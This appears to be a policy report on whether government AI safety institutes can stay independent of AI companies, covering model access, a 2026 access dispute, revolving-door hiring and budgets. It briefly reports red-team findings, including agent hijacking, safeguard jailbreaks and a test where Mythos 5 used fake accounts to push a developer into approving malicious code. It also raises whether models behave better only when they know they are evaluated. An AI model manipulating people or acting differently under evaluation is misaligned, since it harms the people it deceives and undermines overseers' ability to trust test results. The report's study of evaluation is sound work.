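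The institutes got deeper access in 2025. In September, Anthropic said it had given both institutes several configurations of its systems, from unprotected to fully protected, along with the scores its safety filters assigned to each exchange. OpenAI said it had given the UK institute versions of its systems with some safeguards removed, and had let testers read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for biological risks. Neither company mentioned letting the institutes inspect the weights of its main models.

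The US institute used early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates a computer for its user, to find two new security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) notes that more companies have since joined the American arrangements, including Google, Microsoft and xAI.

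### What the agreements say

The US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST announced that the agreements would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and would support joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working with its British counterpart. NIST did not say in the announcement who could review a report before publication, what testers had to keep confidential, or how either side could end an agreement.

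The British government's 2025 memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI are public but not legally binding, so either side can stop cooperating without breaking a contract. A company can also punish an institute by sending the next model two days before launch instead of three weeks, or by leaving out the version without safeguards. Outsiders would find this much harder to notice than a complete withdrawal.

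The developer usually sees the results before the public does and can comment on them. How much this threatens independence depends on what the company may change. A company that can only correct errors has little control over the conclusions. One that can remove confidential information may be able to remove the evidence for a conclusion, so that readers have to take it on trust. A company with a right of approval can stop publication.

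METR has been unusually open about the terms of its access. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text in return for giving METR more access and background information than usual. METR added that this was not true of the other reports on its website. Readers can consider such terms when judging a report only if the terms are disclosed.

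### How the UK institute lost early access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). On 9 September several outlets, following the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had not submitted it to the UK institute. Jones (2026) wrote in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never before bypassed the institute when releasing a model.

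Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available to American vetting organisations. It said in its announcement that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. It did not explain why a government testing body in an allied country should wait along with ordinary customers.

The Cabinet Office responded mildly in public, saying that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". But Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier AI. The timing was awkward for ministers because the chair of the House of Commons science committee had asked, in her letter of 4 September, how confident the government was that developers tested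 their models robustly before release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

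A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the policy. The first was that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that is good at hacking, because American agencies could use the delay to repair their own software. The second was "because they're American companies". That reason is unrelated to how dangerous a model is, and it would still apply after every American system had been repaired.

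Politico's story appeared two days after the launch of three other models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request also covered these. Once they were public, the UK institute could at least test them as any customer could. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. METR, an American non-profit, had tested Opus 5.5 before its launch, so for a time it may have had better access to Anthropic's models than the British government did.

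It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the American order prompted the company's decision. But the press reported the decision about two weeks before it reported the request. The official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, so Anthropic may have heard of it privately before September. However, Jones reports that the UK institute tested OpenAI's Astra the week Mythos 5.1 came out, even though OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity ability as "critical". If the policy already existed, it did not keep every dangerous model from British testers.

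The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), relaying the Telegraph's report, said American developers could now give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The reversal did not require them to do so.

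Narayan said the next day that he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether this would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1 it was longer, since 40 days passed between the model's launch and the reported reversal. In that time Anthropic and OpenAI together released at least four models (Mythos 5.1 and the three from 22 September). An institute can therefore miss several tests during even a short interruption.

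In this episode, a foreign government interrupted British testers' access to private companies' models. This differs from the usual worry about capture, in which a company punishes an institute for an unwelcome report. There is no sign that anything the institute had published caused the White House's request, so milder reports would probably not have prevented it. The companies had good reason to take even a request seriously, because in June the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models.

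To regain access, the institute needed a minister to lobby for it, and it may need him again. That gives it another reason, besides its reliance on government funding, to avoid embarrassing him.

### When silence pays

A simple numerical model can show how fear of losing access might affect a report. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities.

Suppose an institute has written a harsh report, and that publishing it is worth *H* to the institute and the public it serves. If it publishes, the company withdraws access with probability *q*. The withdrawal lasts for *k* rounds of testing, each worth *V*. The expected loss is the probability of withdrawal times everything the institute would then lose, so publication gains more than it costs only if

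*H* > *q* × *k* × *V*

Suppose *H* is 3, *k* is 4 and *V* is 1. If the institute thinks there is an even chance of losing access, *q* is 0.5 and the expected loss is 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 2. This is less than 3, so the institute publishes. If it thinks *q* is 0.9, the expected loss is 3.6, so it stays silent. Its decision changes at *q* = 0.75.

Even honest staff at the institute may withhold a harsh report because they believe the public gains more from four future tests, and they may be right. But a company that understands this reasoning can silence the institute just by seeming likely to withdraw access.

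Real institutes can also publish a milder report, an option the simple model leaves out. If a version with gentler wording and fewer details is worth only 2 but carries a 0.2 chance of withdrawal, its expected loss is 0.8, and it leaves the institute 1.2 better off than silence. With *q* at 0.5, the harsh report leaves it only 1 better off. The institute would therefore soften its findings at a level of risk where the simple model predicts full publication. This seems a more realistic danger than complete silence, because the institute still has something to show the public and its staff can tell themselves that the main message survived.

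The value of future access depends partly on what else the institute does. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents. The more ministers value it for that contact, the more it would lose without access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it develop other strengths, such as helping British companies that test AI and researching ways to trace what AI agents do. They mainly wanted to keep the institute useful if access became less reliable, but such work would also make losing access less damaging and a harsh report easier to publish.

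Interruptions like the one in September can make the institute more willing to publish. If the White House may cut off access whatever the institute writes, staying silent preserves less future access. If each future round has only a 50% chance of taking place even if the institute stays silent, the expected loss at *q* = 0.9 falls from 3.6 to 1.8, and the institute publishes. But it will also know less about new models, so this is a poor way to gain independence. The effect would reverse if the institute came to think that displeasing Washington with a report made the next interruption more likely.

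### What a legal right of access would change

A legal right of access would reduce what a company could take away, but probably not eliminate it. The law might guarantee the institute a copy of each new model, but early warnings and help from engineers would still depend on the company's goodwill. Suppose this voluntary help accounts for 0.6 of the value of each round and is the only part at risk. The table shows how much better off the institute would be than if it published nothing.

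| Report | Chance of withdrawal | Access by consent | Legal right to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Harsh | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Milder | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

If the chance of retaliation is 0.5, the law changes the institute's best choice from the milder report to the harsh one. If the chance is 0.9, the law makes the harsh report better than silence but still worse than the milder report. So a right to access the model would help most against moderate pressure. Companies would have less to withhold if the law also guaranteed access to versions of the model without safeguards, its full reasoning and information about its training.

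A legal right of access does not protect an institute from its own government. If ministers could impose a penalty of 1 for any harsh report, for example by delaying a budget increase, the harsh report in the first row would be worth 0.8 instead of 1.8, and the institute would again prefer the milder version.

A British law might not have solved the problem with Mythos 5.1 either. A duty that applied only to models sold in Britain would not cover a model that a company chose not to sell there. The EU's powers are similarly limited to models offered in the EU. Parliament could write a broader duty for any company with British customers. But if the US government then prohibited a company from sharing its model, the company would have to break one country's law, and an American company would probably obey the American one.

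### Would anyone notice a softened report?

There is no publicly documented case of an institute softening a finding because it feared losing access, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The public sees the finished report, but not the earlier drafts, the company's comments or any tests that staff decided not to run. There would also be no retaliation to report if an institute had avoided it by holding back.

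The institutes have published some unflattering results. Their joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet said that testers had got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, and Anthropic continued to work with both institutes. The report also noted that the result was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. That context is useful, but a company would also want readers to know it, and the text doesn't show whether anyone added it to please Anthropic.

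The UK institute has also protected companies more directly by leaving out their names. In May 2024 it published test results for five models, identified only by colours such as Red and Purple. It reported that all were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Anonymity may have made it easier to publish while access was still new and fragile, but it meant that customers could not use the results to choose a safer model, and it spared each company individual embarrassment.

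The best recent evidence of candour comes from one of the institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

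The second explanation would be much worse for a developer, because good behaviour in tests might then not continue after release. An institute anxious to please could have left the question out, so the public disagreement is encouraging. But Anthropic accepted the main finding about Mythos 5, and the account appeared after the White House had withdrawn its objection to sharing models. This case doesn't show what the institute would do if a company rejected its main finding and was about to decide whether to hand over the next model.

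Outsiders can check by comparing different evaluators' reports and by testing the model once it is public. Former staff may also speak up years later. Journalists can request documents under freedom of information law, but British exemptions for commercial interests and national security could cover most of the correspondence.

Institutes could make softening easier to detect by publishing the terms of access with each report: how many days testers had, which kinds of access they requested, what the company refused, and which changes it asked for. Transluce has promised to publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's refusals, so a company can evidently accept some of this disclosure. Such a record would reveal pressure that a company applied openly, but would miss anything a researcher left out of the first draft because they guessed the company would object.

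## Does hiring from AI companies compromise evaluators?

A tester might soften a draft report on a company because they used to work there or might do so next. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned at the companies that build them, so an institute that refused to hire them would struggle to do its job. But these hires may have friends, shares and job prospects at the companies they assess.

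### The pay gap

The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recent job advertisement, offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. To reach these figures, the institute has to work around the civil service pay scale by adding a "technical allowance" to base salary. At the top grade, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of almost 29% applies only to the base salary.

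In June 2026 the government offered much more for the AI Security Institute's chief scientist than for an equal co-leader in charge of policy, national security and operations. The institute's job advert *Chief Research Officer* gave a salary of £230,000 to £240,000, while *Director AISI*, published at the same time, offered the co-leader at most £162,500.

| Employer and post | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
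| UK institute, most technical posts | £65,000–£145,000 |
| UK institute, chief research officer | £230,000–£240,000 |
| US institute, ordinary federal scale | Up to just under $200,000 |
| EU AI Office, contract staff | Roughly €50,000–€100,000 before allowances |
| Anthropic, typical US research posts advertised in 2025 | About $315,000–$560,000, plus shares |

The top of the UK institute's normal scale, £145,000, is a little over $190,000 at recent exchange rates, far below the bottom of Anthropic's range. Part of the gap reflects lower salaries in London than in San Francisco, but these figures exclude shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

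Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. In its job advertisements, the institute offers early access to several companies' models and freedom from "product pressure". Early access depends on the companies, so an institute that lost it would probably also find it harder to recruit.

The pay gap also gives staff a financial interest in their next job. Suppose a tester earning £145,000 could move to a company that pays £350,000. Over five years, the tester would earn about £1 million more before tax. Anything that raised the chance of an offer by five percentage points would be worth about £50,000, a third of the tester's yearly salary. This could influence a tester even if nobody at the company mentioned a job. Whether it would make the tester more lenient or more thorough depends on what companies look for when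 they hire.

### The exemption from open competition

British law normally requires the civil service to fill posts through fair and open competition, but section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, make exceptions. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds, including those for temporary appointments, secondments and people with highly specialist skills. The Commission normally has to approve an exception in advance if the post has a director's grade or salary.

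The UK institute asked the Civil Service Commission for help with recruitment in 2024. The people it wanted were used to employers that take about a week from application to first day, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission responded with "class approvals", which let the institute fill a defined type of role without seeking permission for each person. In return, the institute had to hold several technical and behavioural interviews and report its appointments. The Commission later allowed more exceptions and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

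The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whom the institute hired this way at a director's grade or salary. They include the heads of testing and alignment as well as several engineers. All 15 received 24-month temporary appointments.

Fast hiring helps the institute compete, but a two-year contract makes people think about their next job early. Von Knebel warns that the revolving door is a particular problem when staff stay only briefly. The Commission can approve extensions, and its rules allow some temporary staff to become permanent. Even so, the government expected its £230,000 chief research officer to stay at least one year and the director at least three.

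Open competition protects against favouritism in hiring, a real risk in a field where interviewers already know many of the candidates. The Commission's conditions address this risk through the interviews and reporting, but its description of those conditions doesn't mention any check on a candidate's ties to AI companies.

The US institute can use special federal hiring powers to recruit people with scarce skills. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, it can also borrow staff from universities and some non-profits, but not from companies. The EU AI Office has recruited technology specialists as contract staff, which avoids the slow competition for permanent EU posts.

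### Where staff come from and where they go

The UK AI Security Institute's research unit has around 120 people from frontier AI companies, universities and government, according to the institute's *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)*, which doesn't give the number from each. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that the institute had "poached big-name researchers" from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist at the time, had worked at both, and Jade Leung, now the vice-chair, came from OpenAI.

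People have also moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, announced in June 2026 that he was going to OpenAI to lead a new team on AI policy and the company's internal governance. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) called him a vocal critic of both the industry and the government, so public criticism did not prevent OpenAI from hiring him. But Ball did not test models, so his hiring is weak evidence of how companies treat a harsh evaluator.

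These examples don't show how common such moves are. None of the three institutes appears to publish a count of its staff by previous employer or next job. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page lists Irving and Yarin Gal, a former research director, among past leaders but doesn't give their next jobs.

Secondments create a more direct conflict, because a secondee keeps a job at the home employer and expects to return to it. In *Research Director*, a 2025 advertisement for one of its most senior scientific posts, the AI Security Institute said it might be able to support a secondment. A secondee from a university would raise few concerns, but one from an AI company would be helping to direct research on their own employer's models.

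### Rules on shares, recusal and later jobs

Evaluators at all three institutes come under the general rules for their government's staff. The table gives the main ones in simplified form.

| | US institute | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Staff may not work on matters that affect their own holdings, except small stakes in listed companies | Staff declare relevant holdings and follow instructions to keep or sell them | Staff may not handle matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence |
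| Former employer | Staff normally stay out of matters involving it for one year, unless the agency authorises them | Managers decide case by case | Managers decide case by case |
| Next employer | Staff may not work on matters affecting a company while negotiating a job with it | Some leavers need approval for new jobs for up to two years | Leavers must report new jobs for two years, and the Commission can forbid some of them |

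The American rules are the most specific about what a serving official may do, and breaking the rules on shares and job negotiations is a crime. They restrict former officials much less. Former staff may join any company, although they may not represent it before the government on specific matters they handled. Senior officials are also banned from lobbying their old agency for a year. A tester could therefore assess a company's model in March, open talks about a job there in April and start work in May.

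The European Commission can forbid departing staff from taking a job related to what they did in their last three years of service, or attach conditions to it. Britain's rules also allow waiting periods, but they apply most strictly to the most senior officials, and the government has few ways to punish a former civil servant who ignores them.

When Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, took charge of the British government's AI taskforce in 2023, he had a conflict of interest. The government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. Staff who come from a privately held company may find it harder to sell their shares, because they often need the company's permission.

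Recusal, which means staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest, is also hard for a small team to manage. Suppose five people at an institute understand a particular kind of safeguard, and three of them recently worked for the company whose model will be tested next. A strict rule leaves two people to do the test. If managers waive the rule, people with a conflict of interest will help test their former employer's model.

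### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct the US institute, and within days he no longer held the post. Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, an excellent background for running a government institute that tests such systems.

Accounts of Burns's departure differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gave the department's version, that it selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the government asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader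 out in a year* also attributed his removal to his Anthropic ties and said he had lasted four days.

Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". Mitchell noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model anyway.

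If the White House had feared that Burns would be too lenient with Anthropic, the usual remedy would have been to keep him out of matters involving the company for a year. That would have been awkward, because Anthropic is one of the few companies whose models matter most to the institute. But the published accounts contain no mention of this fear, or of any objection to his time at OpenAI, which could have raised a similar concern. The most likely explanation is that the White House objected to Anthropic in particular.

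Burns's experience in industry qualified him for the post, but his tie to a company also gave politicians a reason to remove him before he had tested anything. Critics of the revolving door usually have a different worry, that such a tie will make an official too friendly towards the company. An expert considering such a job now has to guess whether the administration will still be on good terms with their former employer in a year. Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

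### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Economists have two opposed hypotheses about officials who may later work in the industry they oversee. One is that officials treat companies gently in the hope of a job. The other is that they work harder and act tougher, because a strong record makes them more attractive to employers. Von Knebel reports that, in some studies, companies often preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average.

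The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) estimates that examiners granted roughly 13 to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms.

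The examiners were also more generous to other firms that could plausibly have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Both patterns fit favouritism better than the possibility that examiners simply liked a firm's work and then chose to join it. The leniency also harmed the public, since later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, a sign of lower quality.

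By contrast, lawyers at the SEC, the US securities regulator, who later left for private law firms had been tougher enforcers on the whole. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. They measured toughness by the damages collected relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. They also found some signs of leniency in smaller subgroups.

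In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used a large collection of published CVs to follow people's whole careers as they moved between banks and the agencies that supervise them. They found more movement in both directions when enforcement was intense. If supervisors were trading leniency for jobs, one would expect more of them to leave for banks when enforcement was light. The researchers suggested that banks hire supervisors for their knowledge of complicated rules, which is most valuable when regulators are enforcing those rules.

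This study of bank supervisors is weaker evidence about individual behaviour than the patent study, because it compares enforcement and job moves across states and years. A supervisor could still have done one bank a favour during a strict period. The study also points to a different distortion, since officials who profit from understanding complicated rules have a reason to keep them complicated. More supervisors left for the private sector during booms, which is discouraging for AI safety institutes recruiting during one.

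A related study shows that bank examiners can be lenient for reasons unrelated to their next job. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks, on a schedule the banks don't control. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that both gave to the same banks under the same rules. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient.

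The researchers tested a revolving-door explanation and found no support for it. State supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, and a lack of resources explained part of the difference. An AI safety institute whose ministers want rapid adoption of AI could develop the same bias, even if none of its staff wanted to work for an AI company.

### What carries over to AI testing

Patent examiners and SEC lawyers differ in who sees their work and who benefits from it. An examiner makes many small decisions that attract little attention, and granting a patent too easily helps the law firm that filed the application. An SEC lawyer argues in court against skilled opponents, who may remember a good performance when they are hiring. Tough enforcement also creates business for law firms that defend the accused.

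Finding a jailbreak that the developer missed demonstrates a skill that AI companies need. Choosing between "significant" and "moderate" in a public report is more like the examiner's small, unnoticed decision. The prospect of a company job may therefore encourage AI evaluators to look hard for flaws but describe them gently in public. No study has tested this prediction on AI evaluators, but it suggests that the wording of their reports deserves more scrutiny than their technical effort.

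The small size of the field strengthens both effects. A patent examiner has many law firms to choose from, whereas an AI tester who wants to work on the most capable models has only a few possible employers and may have assessed all of them. Reputations also spread quickly. Colleagues would probably notice if a tester kept missing obvious flaws, but a company might also hear that a tester was difficult.

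Testers who rely on voluntary access also face a pressure that most patent examiners and bank supervisors don't. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with AI companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Even a tester who didn't want a company job would have this reason to be diplomatic.

The studies also provide more evidence about people leaving for industry than about people arriving from it. A former Anthropic researcher might trust the company's account of its safeguards too readily, or might know where to look for their weaknesses. They could also be unfair to OpenAI without being lenient toward Anthropic. The four studies provide little evidence about which of these is most common.

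Any effect of company ties on evaluators' findings would also be hard to measure at the institutes. Suppose testers judged a company's safeguards weak in 60% of their reports when they had ties to the company, and in 70% when they did not. A researcher would need about 350 reports from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The UK institute had tested a little over 30 models by the end of 2025.

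### Safeguards with evidence behind them

A second, independent measurement is the safeguard with the best support. It was part of the system that made pollution auditors in the Gujarat trial more honest. Similarly, the American bank study could measure the difference between state and federal supervisors only because both examined the same banks. An institute could have staff without ties to the developer repeat part of each test and review the wording of the report. Another country's institute could do the same if the developer agreed to share the model.

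The evidence on waiting periods is more mixed. In the United States, some restrictions on former officials apply only to those who earned more than a set salary. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022) found an unusual number of federal employees earning just below that threshold. They estimated that in the agencies most exposed to industry, 32% of regulators kept their pay under it, giving up about 5% of what they could have earned. Those regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules. Officials clearly want to avoid a waiting period, and a salary threshold gives them a way to do it.

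A waiting period for all testers would close that gap but make recruitment considerably harder. The UK institute's 15 recruits have two-year contracts. Few researchers would accept two years at a lower salary if they then had to wait another two before joining a leading company. A six-month ban on joining a company whose model they had just tested would be easier to accept if the institute paid their salary in the meantime, though nobody has tested such a rule on AI evaluators.

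There is less direct evidence for selling shares and staying out of matters that involve a recent employer, but both remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. Anonymity might help too. TIME reported that AI companies had agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual British testers to identify themselves. The purpose was to stop companies from watching the government's evaluations, but anonymity also makes it harder for a company to reward or punish the person who ran a test. The protection is weaker when staff sign the published report or present the results to the company.

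Publishing evaluators' employment histories would make it easier to check for bias. The Civil Service Commission already publishes the name, job title and contract length of many senior recruits. If it added their previous employer, and later their next one, outsiders could compare an evaluator's career with the reports they worked on.

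## Who pays, and whether the money lasts or bends the findings

An institute's budget limits the salaries it can offer and the number of models it can test properly. A government that dislikes the institute's findings can therefore weaken it by cutting its funding, without changing its mandate or replacing its director. If AI companies paid instead, ministers would have less power over the institute, but it might be more reluctant to upset the companies.

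### Two very different budgets

For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, Congress gave the US institute "up to $10,000,000", as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. That wording sets a maximum but no minimum. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put the institute's current budget at $11.0 million. NIST may have taken the extra $1 million from the $55 million or more that Congress set aside for all its AI research.

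The UK institute's funding is planned several years ahead. In its research plans, DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years.

| Year | US institute (October to September) | UK institute (April to March) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | Up to $10 million from Congress, $11.0 million by NIST's count | £66 million |
| 2026–27 | Undecided in mid-November: the White House asked for $28.0 million, a House committee offered up to $15 million | £60 million |
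| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | Nothing yet | £60 million a year |

The British figures leave out the £120 million that the government announced in October 2026.

The Associated Press story on ABC News put the US institute's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British figure. The official documents support this. The British figure of £60 million is about $79 million at $1.32 to the pound, almost eight times the US budget. If the US budget is $11.0 million, as NIST reports, it is closer to one-seventh of the British one. Once the British government starts spending its extra money, the gap will widen unless Congress also provides more.

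The EU's AI Office has no comparable budget of its own. It is part of a Commission department and draws on that department's staff and programmes. The EU's seven-year budget plan runs until the end of 2027, and member states have to agree on it unanimously. That makes the total hard to cut midway, but the Commission can still move people and money between its units.

If an employee costs $300,000 a year, including pension, office space and administration, $10 million pays for roughly 33 people for a year and leaves almost nothing for computing. Anthropic and OpenAI alone released at least four models in the 40 days after 1 September, a rate of about 36 a year. That was a busy period, so suppose all the leading developers together make 30 major releases a year. If a third of the staff manage the institute, negotiate with companies and write standards, 22 are left to test models, and each release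 gets a little under nine person-months.

Nine people could run a decent routine check in a month, but they would have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and safeguards, and would have no time to develop new tests. Spending a fifth of the budget on computing would cut the total staff to about 26. At the same cost per person, the UK institute's £60 million would pay for more than 260 people.

A small budget can also make an institute less independent. Testers who are short of time and computing power have to rely more on the developer's own results, which exposes them to information capture.

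### How a change of government reaches the budget

An American agency needs new funding every year and often gets it late. The president signed the Commerce Department's fiscal 2026 funding law on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year (Congressional Research Service, 2026). When Congress is late, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's rate of spending and bars most new programmes. An institute funded this way would struggle to promise a job to a researcher who has an offer from Anthropic. A hostile administration can request less money, and because Congress wrote "up to" before the amount, it can also spend less than Congress allowed.

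Gates and Szakal report that the Trump administration's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the institute's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, while cutting NIST as a whole from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of that cut would fall on local projects that members of Congress had added, but even excluding those projects, NIST would lose 28%. Staff in NIST's other laboratories would therefore have good reason to want some of the institute's money back under the next president.

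The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered up to $15 million and told NIST to spend part of it on grants for securing AI chips and verifying their location, but did not say how much. If the grants took $5 million, the institute would have no more for its other work than Congress gave it in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft dated 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Even if H.R. 9363 became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the $20 million a year in the bill.

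British funding is steadier. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed the science department's plan, the first multi-year budget since 2022, because it makes long-term planning easier. An institute that knows its budget to March 2030 can offer longer contracts and start research that takes three years.

But the plan is a statement of intent, and ministers can change it without a new law. DSIT said its figures were a guide and that it would move money away from work that wasn't delivering the expected results. When the government founded the institute in 2023, it promised steady funding for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money. Ministers decide whether the institute has met these conditions. Britain must also hold a general election by August 2029, before the plan ends, and a new government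 usually reviews its predecessor's spending.

The £60 million is 9% below the 2025–26 figure, and at 2% inflation it would be worth about £56.5 million by the last year of the plan. The department said it would "maintain current operations", while models were becoming more numerous and more expensive to test. In the same plan, the budget of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, rises from £220 million to £400 million. If ministers spread the extra £120 million over the last three years of the plan, the institute would have £100 million a year. But they added that money within a year of publishing the plan, and they could withdraw it just as quickly.

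Some budgets favour particular findings even when nobody makes a threat. The White House wants its $17 million increase to serve "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The listed purposes also include tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and studies of Chinese models. A report on flaws in a DeepSeek model would help justify that money next year, but one on flaws in an American model that the government was promoting abroad would not.

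The British money has a similar origin. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the institute's £240 million for the four years was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy and public services. Supporters of that plan can reasonably argue that testing builds the trust people need before they adopt AI, but this argument is strongest when the institute's findings are reassuring.

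### Why OpenAI wants a bigger institute

AI companies have lobbied for larger public budgets too. In June 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked members of Congress to spend more on AI testing at the Commerce Department and to hire scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also urged them to reject any requirement for federal approval before a model's release. OpenAI had just published a policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Its summary, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), proposed making the US institute the federal government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety".

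Critics suspect that OpenAI is offering government evaluators money instead of power. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) pointed out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model's deployment. On this reading, a well-funded institute would give OpenAI's models the credibility of a government test without the risk of a blocked launch.

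Mowshowitz took a kinder view in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, writing that the blueprint exceeded his expectations "a lot". He quotes a summary in which evaluation would be mandatory for the most capable models. If so, OpenAI was offering more than money, because it could no longer withhold its next model from evaluators after a harsh report.

OpenAI's later lobbying also complicates the critics' reading. In September the company asked Congress for mandatory national rules, with independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). A gate could mean that a developer must have a model tested before launch, or that the model must pass the test. Only the first meaning is compatible with what Altman told Congress in June.

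The company has other reasons to want a strong federal tester. OpenAI argued in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state could fully match the federal government's expertise and access, and that Congress should build a single national system from the similar laws some states had passed. One set of rules would be cheaper for OpenAI to follow. According to Farrell's (2026) *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, the company also prefers the civilian institute to the National Security Agency as its evaluator. A civilian body is more likely to publish its results, but a company might also find it easier to deal with than an intelligence agency.

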